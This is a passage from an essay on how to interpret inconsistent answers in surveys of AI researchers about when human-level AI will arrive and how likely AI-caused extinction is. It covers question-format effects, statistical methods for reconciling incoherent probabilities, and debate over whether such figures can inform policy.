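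The group's date for a 50% chance moved from 2062 to 2076. With only 49 people, the change wasn't statistically significant overall. When Zhang and colleagues analysed the two formats separately, the change was significant among people who gave probabilities for fixed years (p = 0.03) but not among people who gave years for fixed probabilities (p = 0.86).

These results don't show how consistent each person's answers were. A group average stays the same if everybody repeats their answer, but also if half the group adds 30 years and the other half subtracts 30. Zhang and colleagues also tested the average of each person's change and found nothing significant, but increases and decreases cancel out there too. Measuring individual consistency would require the correlation between each person's 2016 and 2019 answers. Even with only 49 pairs, a correlation of 0.4 could be distinguished from zero,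 though not reliably from 0.6.

Three years is also a long time between interviews. A researcher who changed their forecast from 40 years to 20 after seeing what language models could do would look as unreliable as one who guessed both times. A second questionnaire after three or four weeks would avoid most of that problem. AI Impacts may already have useful data, because Grace and colleagues mention that many researchers have taken the survey more than once. If some took part in three rounds and AI Impacts can still match their answers, it could apply Heise's formula.

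In LEAP, 74% of panelists stayed within one level on the importance scale after nine months. If they had picked levels 7, 8 and 9 at random each time, 78% would have done so, because only those who picked 7 once and 9 once would have moved further. The real answers were probably more spread out than that, so the 74% probably indicates some stability, but it's impossible to say how much without the full distribution.

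### Answers about life after HLMI

ESPAI also asks about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems that do research make progress much faster, including progress in AI. AI Impacts gave each respondent one of three questions in 2023:

| Question | Answers | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Is the argument for an explosion within five years broadly correct? | 299 | About even chance |
| Will technological progress dramatically speed up after HLMI? | 298 | 20% within 2 years, 80% within 30 |
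| Will machines be vastly better than humans at all professions after HLMI? | 282 | 10% within 2 years, 60% within 30 |

The answers rise with time, as they should, but this is weak evidence that respondents already held beliefs about the question. Each person filled in the two boxes one after the other, and anybody paying attention would put the larger number in the second box, even if they had never heard of an intelligence explosion.

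The comparison between groups is a little more informative. People gave lower probabilities to machines that are vastly better at *every* profession than to a general speed-up in technology, although nobody saw both questions. They evidently responded to the content of the questions, but they could have done that with a moment's thought. Nearly all of these medians have been the same since 2016, which might mean that researchers have a firm view of what follows HLMI, or that the same questions prompt the same quick reasoning each time.

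Giving the argument an even chance doesn't conflict with the other answers either. A smooth curve through 20% at two years and 80% at thirty would reach about 30% at five years. But the argument is only that feedback *could* make progress ten times faster in that time, so someone can find it plausible and still expect a slower change.

Interviews give a better idea of how detailed researchers' views are. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 of them called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. The interviewees largely agreed that AI agents would get better at coding, then mathematics and eventually AI development, until the agents worked as developers themselves. Their predictions about what would happen after that point diverged.

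The pattern suggests that researchers know most about the steps closest to their work and have to improvise about later ones, though people can disagree even when each of them has a view. These 25 people may also have thought about the subject far more than the average survey respondent.

### Vague and divided beliefs about dates

The evidence on dates best fits a mixture of vague and divided beliefs. Researchers seem to have a general sense of how fast AI is moving, which changed a lot in response to the events of 2022 and 2023. But their answers don't seem to be based on any single date for HLMI or FAOL.

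In its original form, Achen's explanation can't account for the main conflicts. Random errors in hundreds of answers largely cancel out, so they can't make the average predicted wait in one group almost four times as long as in another. Researchers could still have definite beliefs if they systematically understood "task" more narrowly than the survey team intended. This narrower reading probably explains part of the gap between HLMI and FAOL, but it doesn't explain why researchers give different dates for the same event in different answer formats.

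The effect of the format appeared in 2019 too. Zhang and colleagues ran a regression that included format, citations, workplace and familiarity with AI safety. Format was among the few variables that clearly predicted a person's HLMI date, although they warn that their results wouldn't survive a correction for the number of tests. They describe the waits in the fixed-probabilities format as 57% shorter, but their coefficient of −0.57 is on a logarithmic scale and corresponds to about 43%, which is still a large effect for a feature of the question that has nothing to do with AI.

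It is harder to choose between Lewis's divided beliefs and the half-formed thoughts that Zaller and Feldman describe. The gap between HLMI and FAOL has appeared in every round, so the two questions must reliably bring different things to mind, but both accounts allow for that. They differ on whether the same person would give similar answers if asked again. A researcher who says 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL, and repeats both answers a month later, has two separate and fairly stable beliefs. If the HLMI answer varies between 10 and 40, the researcher is working it out afresh each time.

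Researchers probably also have less developed beliefs about more remote questions. Most respondents could say something informed about when a machine will replicate a machine-learning paper, but far fewer are likely to have had a date in mind for the automation of the last human occupation.

### Little behind the extinction percentages

Many respondents probably had no percentage for extinction in mind before they saw the question. Few had thought a great deal about the subject, and most chose a round number. They do seem to hold a qualitative belief that the risk is worth taking seriously. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. In the 2023 survey, 54% called the problem in Stuart Russell's argument "very important" or among the most important in the field.

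The percentages fit less well with some of the other answers. Only 31% thought working on Russell's problem today was more valuable than working on other problems in AI, and 30% thought it was less valuable. In another group of respondents, 55% said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. One would expect a real belief in a 5% or 10% chance of human extinction to have more influence on what people consider worth working on, although someone with that belief could still give these answers, for example because they thought nothing useful could be done yet.

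Some respondents surely mean the number they give. In the 2024 round, 26% gave extinction or similar disempowerment at least a 25% chance, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Some of them have presumably followed the arguments for years. Others may have written 50% because they had no idea. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin showed in *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?* (1999) that people commonly use 50% this way in surveys.

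A person who believes only that the risk is "small but real" can answer 5% to one question and 10% to another without changing their mind. Very few researchers may therefore believe that one cause of extinction is more probable than all causes together, even though the figure for loss of control is higher. A retest would also help. If the same person's answer to the same wording often moves between 5% and 10% within a month, a difference of that size between two wordings is almost no evidence of what that person believes.

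## What can a user of the surveys do with answers that conflict?

A civil servant writing a briefing on what AI researchers think about extinction will find a median estimate of 5% for all AI causes and 10% for one of those causes. Even though many respondents may have had no percentage in mind, the civil servant has to handle the conflict somehow. They can report all the figures, correct them by calculation, trust some respondents more than others, or persuade survey teams to ask differently.

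### Report every wording

A user can give the range of results across wordings, as Grace and colleagues do in their abstract, where they report that 38% to 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more. Giving a range requires no new assumptions and shows readers that the wording matters.

The range of answers covers only the wordings that AI Impacts tried, so it isn't a margin of error. The college graduates who answered 2% in one format and 1 in 30 million in another show how much wider such a range could get. The wordings also describe different events. Extinction within 100 years is only part of the total risk, so its figure isn't a low estimate of the total.

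For the dates, Adamczewski would merge the questions but also show how much researchers disagree. He suggests reporting a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, and adding that the middle half of researchers put the chance by 2048 between 1% and 60%. He concedes that part of this spread comes from the wording of the questions, so a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of divided.

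Whether a range is too wide depends on the decision. Someone who starts a 40-year career in 2026 will retire in 2066. In the 2024 survey, machines had an even chance of mastering all tasks by 2042 and all occupations by 2098. Retirement falls between those dates, so the conflict matters a great deal to this person. A government that would pay for research on controlling AI if the risk of extinction were 2% would pay for it whether the risk was 5% or 10%. Users can check whether the conflict affects their decision without knowing which answer is right, and it's worth doing so before trying to correct anything.

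### Repair one person's numbers

Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, proposed adjusting inconsistent probabilities so that they fit together. Land surveyors use geometry to do the same with the measured sides and angles of a field, which rarely fit together exactly because every measurement contains some error. In the paper's simplest method, the analyst chooses the coherent set of probabilities with the smallest total squared distance from the stated ones. One person's probabilities for five causes of his own death added up to only 83%, so Lindley, Tversky and Brown raised each by 3.4 percentage points to bring the total to 100%.

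Now take a researcher who gives 5% to extinction from any AI cause and 10% to extinction through loss of control. If *x* and *y* are the corrected percentages, the task is to minimize

(*x* − 5)² + (*y* − 10)², with *y* no larger than *x*

The calculation gives 7.5% for both. This pair is coherent, but the calculation doesn't show which of the original answers was wrong. The researcher may have forgotten about loss of control when answering the broad question, in which case the total should be at least 10%. Or the words "human inability to control" may have made the danger seem greater than the researcher thinks it is, in which case 5% was right.

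The corrected pair also leaves no probability for any other AI catastrophe, such as one caused by terrorists with an engineered virus. The same happens whenever two nested answers are in the wrong order, because the nearest coherent pair makes them equal. As with the two fire forecasts, the gain in accuracy is guaranteed but tiny.

Lindley and colleagues quote the statistician Leonard Savage, who complained in 1954 that people can use probability theory to detect an inconsistency but not to decide how to remove it. He wrote that in practice people give up the opinion they are less sure of. Lindley and colleagues therefore ask for a range around each answer and give less weight to answers with wide ranges. If the researcher says "4% to 6%" for any AI cause but "2% to 18%" for loss of control, the second range is eight times as wide, so that answer gets 1/64 as much weight as the first, and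 both corrected figures are 5.1%. Other technical choices matter less. For example, with equal weights, measuring distance in log-odds, which treats a change from 1% to 2% as larger than one from 50% to 51%, gives 7.1% instead of 7.5%.

ESPAI doesn't ask for such ranges. Adding them would make the questionnaire slightly longer, but they'd be useful even if nobody adjusted the conflicting answers, because a respondent who writes "0% to 50%" is acknowledging that they have no clear view.

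Combining two estimates can also give a more precise one. Lindley and colleagues imagine someone who puts the chance of an energy crisis at 70%. Asked separately, the same person says 50% if a new solar technology appears and 80% if it doesn't, and considers the two cases equally likely. Those answers imply 65%, and reconciling that with the original 70% gives 67%. If the errors in the answers are independent, the reconciled figure is three times as precise as the original. But one person's errors usually aren't independent, because the same worries and blind spots influence every answer, so the gain is usually much smaller.

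These methods aim to recover what the respondent believes, but a user usually wants to know what will happen. Lindley and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, in which an outside observer uses the answers as evidence. If a weather forecaster says 60% before every rainy day and 40% before every dry one, an observer who knows this can be certain of rain on hearing "60%", even though the forecaster's probabilities are poorly calibrated. The observer needs a track record to learn this pattern, and nobody can have a track record of predicting human extinction.

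### Repair a whole survey

Averaging is the usual way to combine experts' forecasts. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* points out that this requires every expert to give coherent forecasts and to answer every question. By design, ESPAI respondents do not all answer every question.

An alternative is the coherent approximation principle, which Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi introduced in 2006. The analyst looks for one coherent set of probabilities with the smallest total distance from the whole panel's stated answers, an idea that *Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017) calls "minimal mutilation". A missing answer adds nothing to the total distance.

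Using squared distance, the 2023 extinction answers are easy to repair this way. The nearest coherent figures for the broad and loss-of-control questions are again equal. Both are the average of the two means, weighted by the number of answers:

(1,321 × 16.2% + 661 × 19.4%) / 1,982 ≈ 17.3%

The mean for extinction within 100 years, 14.4%, is already below this and stays as it is.

The 17.3% figure depends on how many people got each wording. If AI Impacts had given the loss-of-control question to the larger group and the means had been the same, the result would have been 18.3%. The difference is small, but it doesn't reflect anyone's beliefs about AI. The calculation also attributes the entire risk to loss of control, although most respondents worried about other dangers too.

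When the same people answer several questions, an analyst can also choose whether to repair each person's answers before averaging them or average first and repair the result. Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, introduces the problem with two invented flu experts. Amira gives a pandemic in 2019 a 50% chance of happening and a 10% chance of not happening, while Benito gives 20% and 60%. If the analyst adds equal amounts to both numbers until they total 100%, the chance of a pandemic is 50% in either order. If the analyst scales them up in proportion, repairing first gives 54% and averaging first gives 50%.

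With nested events, the order can matter even when distance is squared. Suppose the researcher who answered 5% and 10% has a colleague who gives 20% to any AI cause and 5% to loss of control:

| | Any AI cause | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Average first, then repair | 12.5% | 7.5% |
| Repair each person, then average | 13.75% | 6.25% |

In the first row, the averages are already in the right order, so the repair changes nothing and the researcher's mistake remains in the result.

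Making conflicting answers consistent is most questionable for the dates. The pooled 2023 forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines would master every task by 2047, and a little under 20% that they would master every occupation by then. If both questions get equal weight, the nearest coherent figure is about 34%, but Adamczewski, who merged the same answers and took medians, got 20% by 2048. Reasonable technical choices can therefore produce very different compromises from the same data. If respondents took "task" to mean something smaller than a job, their answers never conflicted, and merging them mixes forecasts of two different events.

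### Give coherent respondents more weight

An analyst can give more weight to people whose answers are consistent, instead of changing anyone's answers. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* bases each forecaster's weight on how much their answers to several related questions contradict each other. In two studies, weighting the forecasts and adjusting them for consistency improved accuracy by up to 30% compared with a simple average. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* also combines weighting with adjustment, but for large panels whose members forecast different events, which is closer to ESPAI's design.

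David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami reported a larger gain in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018). They made each analyst's probabilities add up to 100% and then averaged across analysts, which reduced the mean error by 61%. That figure includes the benefit of averaging, which can be large even when the probabilities aren't adjusted first. Ariely, Au and colleagues note that the average of several people's estimates is generally better than the individual estimates (*The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges*, 2000).

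These gains may not carry over to forecasts about advanced AI. The analysts' problem had a right answer that could be calculated from the information they had, so anyone who gave contradictory answers had probably mishandled that information. Nobody has enough information to calculate when machines will be able to do every job, and even a careful forecaster may be wrong by decades.

Coherence is also easy to achieve with extreme views. A respondent who answers 0% to every extinction question, or 100% to every one, passes every check. A respondent who weighs several scenarios and gives each a separate number has many more chances to be inconsistent. Weighting answers by coherence could therefore give more influence to the people who have thought the least.

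Weighting respondents by the coherence of their answers can reduce the influence of people who write 50% because they have no idea. If they give 50% each to extinction through loss of control, extinction from another AI cause, and no extinction from AI, the total is 150% and their weight falls. This wouldn't work with ESPAI's current questions, because answering 50% for loss of control and 50% for all AI causes is coherent.

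With the survey's current questions, the best available check compares a person's extinction answer with the same person's answer on "extremely bad" outcomes. But some people who fail this check may not consider a loss of human power, which the extinction question also covers, extremely bad. Giving their answers less weight would penalize them for how they read the question.

### Let respondents settle the conflict

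Lindley and colleagues acknowledge that it would be much simpler to show people their inconsistency and let them resolve it as they see fit. They prefer a formal model because it makes clear what information is needed to resolve the inconsistency. But respondents know things that no model can recover from two numbers, such as whether they misread a word.

Pointing out a contradiction doesn't always remove it. Some contradictions remained after the emails to economists and AI experts about their economic forecasts. An on-screen warning, shown while the question is still fresh in respondents' minds, would probably work better than an email.

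AI Impacts could add a consistency check to ESPAI without losing the comparison with earlier rounds. Each respondent would first see one wording at random, as now, and then a second wording on the next page. If the two answers conflicted, the respondent would see them together and say which one they wanted to change, and why. Analysts could then count how many people raised the broad figure because they had forgotten a danger, and how many lowered the narrow one because its wording had misled them.

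The order of the two questions would need careful handling. People who are asked about loss of control first and answer 10% will probably give at least 10% to AI causes of any kind, while people who are asked the broad question first and answer 5% will probably give no more than 5% to loss of control. Everyone's answers would then be coherent, but the two groups would disagree about the total risk only because of the question order. By comparing the groups' totals, analysts could tell whether respondents had reconciled two real opinions or had just adjusted the second number to fit the first.

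### Rate the evidence for each claim

A more radical proposal is to stop asking for the total and have experts judge the separate claims that lead to it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has a well-developed model for this. Its authors rate the evidence for each finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They combine the two ratings into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. If the evidence supports a probability, they can add a term with a fixed meaning, such as "likely" for at least 66% or "very unlikely" for at most 10%.

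A panel on AI might rate the evidence that companies have strong incentives to build systems that act on their own, or that such systems seek power in unintended ways. These claims are narrower than "AI will cause human extinction", and researchers can check some of them separately. A government that learned that the evidence was robust for the first claim and limited for the second would also know what research to fund, which it could not learn from a 5% median for extinction.

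Breaking the question into parts doesn't remove the inconsistencies, because several of them occur in answers about the parts. Researchers predicted a later date for automating surgery than for automating all tasks, and they gave different dates for automating retail salespeople depending on the answer format. A panel that rated the claims "machines will be able to do a surgeon's work by 2050" and "machines will be able to do every task by 2050" could also contradict itself by rating the second as more likely than the first.

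Words can also hide contradictions that numbers reveal. The table translates some of the 2023 answers into the IPCC's terms:

| Answer | Number | IPCC term |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task by 2047 | 50% | About as likely as not (33–66%) |
| Machines can do every occupation by 2047 | just under 20% | Unlikely (0–33%) |
| Extinction from any AI cause (median) | 5% | Very unlikely (0–10%) |
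| Extinction through loss of control (median) | 10% | Very unlikely (0–10%) |

The conflict over dates is still visible, but the one over extinction has disappeared. For the extinction medians, this is arguably an advantage of ratings, since respondents probably never meant to distinguish 5% from 10%. The case for ratings is weaker when the survey asks about a chain of claims. If a panel calls each of six steps "likely", the chance of all six could be anything from about 8% (0.66⁶) to 100%, so almost any overall estimate would fit the ratings. A minister who needs to know the overall risk would have to guess, and nobody could check the guess for coherence.

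Answers are even harder to compare when the questions use vaguer words. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of researchers who had published at computational linguistics conferences. Only 36% agreed that it was "plausible" that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. In ESPAI, most respondents gave at least a 5% chance to extinction or similar disempowerment. The two groups may disagree about AI, or only about whether a 5% chance is "plausible".

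The IPCC's fixed scales avoid some of that trouble, but much of their value comes from being used by authors who spend years reading the literature and have to answer reviewers' comments. If AI Impacts put the same scales into a 15-minute questionnaire, many respondents would rate evidence they had never read. The scales therefore suit a small panel with time to study, which could give numbers as well as ratings.

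### Are the probabilities good enough for policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think governments shouldn't rely on such numbers at all. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), they consider three ways to justify a probability. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but AI has never caused human extinction. Astronomers can calculate the risk of an asteroid impact from well-tested physics, but no comparable theory exists for AI. That leaves personal judgment, and nobody can measure how well people judge an event this rare. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a government restricting people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and that a forecaster's hunch doesn't meet this standard.

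The conflicting answers support part of this argument. If a question about one cause can produce a higher estimate than a question about all causes, the estimates are too unstable for a cost-benefit calculation in which 5% and 10% lead to different decisions.

Grace and colleagues say that AI experts' predictions can be one piece of evidence, alongside trends in AI progress, economic models, tests of current systems and the judgments of professional forecasters, though they aren't "a reliable guide to objective truth". They also note that averages of many noisy predictions can be fairly accurate. Averaging helps when people's errors differ, but a misleading wording pushes a whole group in the same direction. Surveying more people would make the average more precise without correcting that shared error.

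The alternatives they list don't agree any better. Median dates for advanced AI range from 2052 to later than 3000 across models, while in 2025 forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a date of 2031. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters, 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among specialists in existential risk. The highest of these is more than twelve times the lowest. Somebody who rejects the surveys because of a conflict between 5% and 10% therefore won't find more consistent estimates among these alternatives.

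Defenders of such forecasts often add that governments can't avoid judging the risk, because doing nothing makes sense only if the danger is small or can't be reduced. In response, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk of extinction were negligible. One example is requiring companies to report serious incidents, which would also help with fraud and hacking.

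Side benefits can justify many cheap measures but not the expensive ones. A government considering a long halt to training new models has to decide whether the danger is large enough to justify it. The surveys give it some reason to take the danger seriously, since no wording has produced a median below 5%. To decide how much a halt would be worth, it would need better evidence about how a catastrophe could happen and whether a halt would prevent it.
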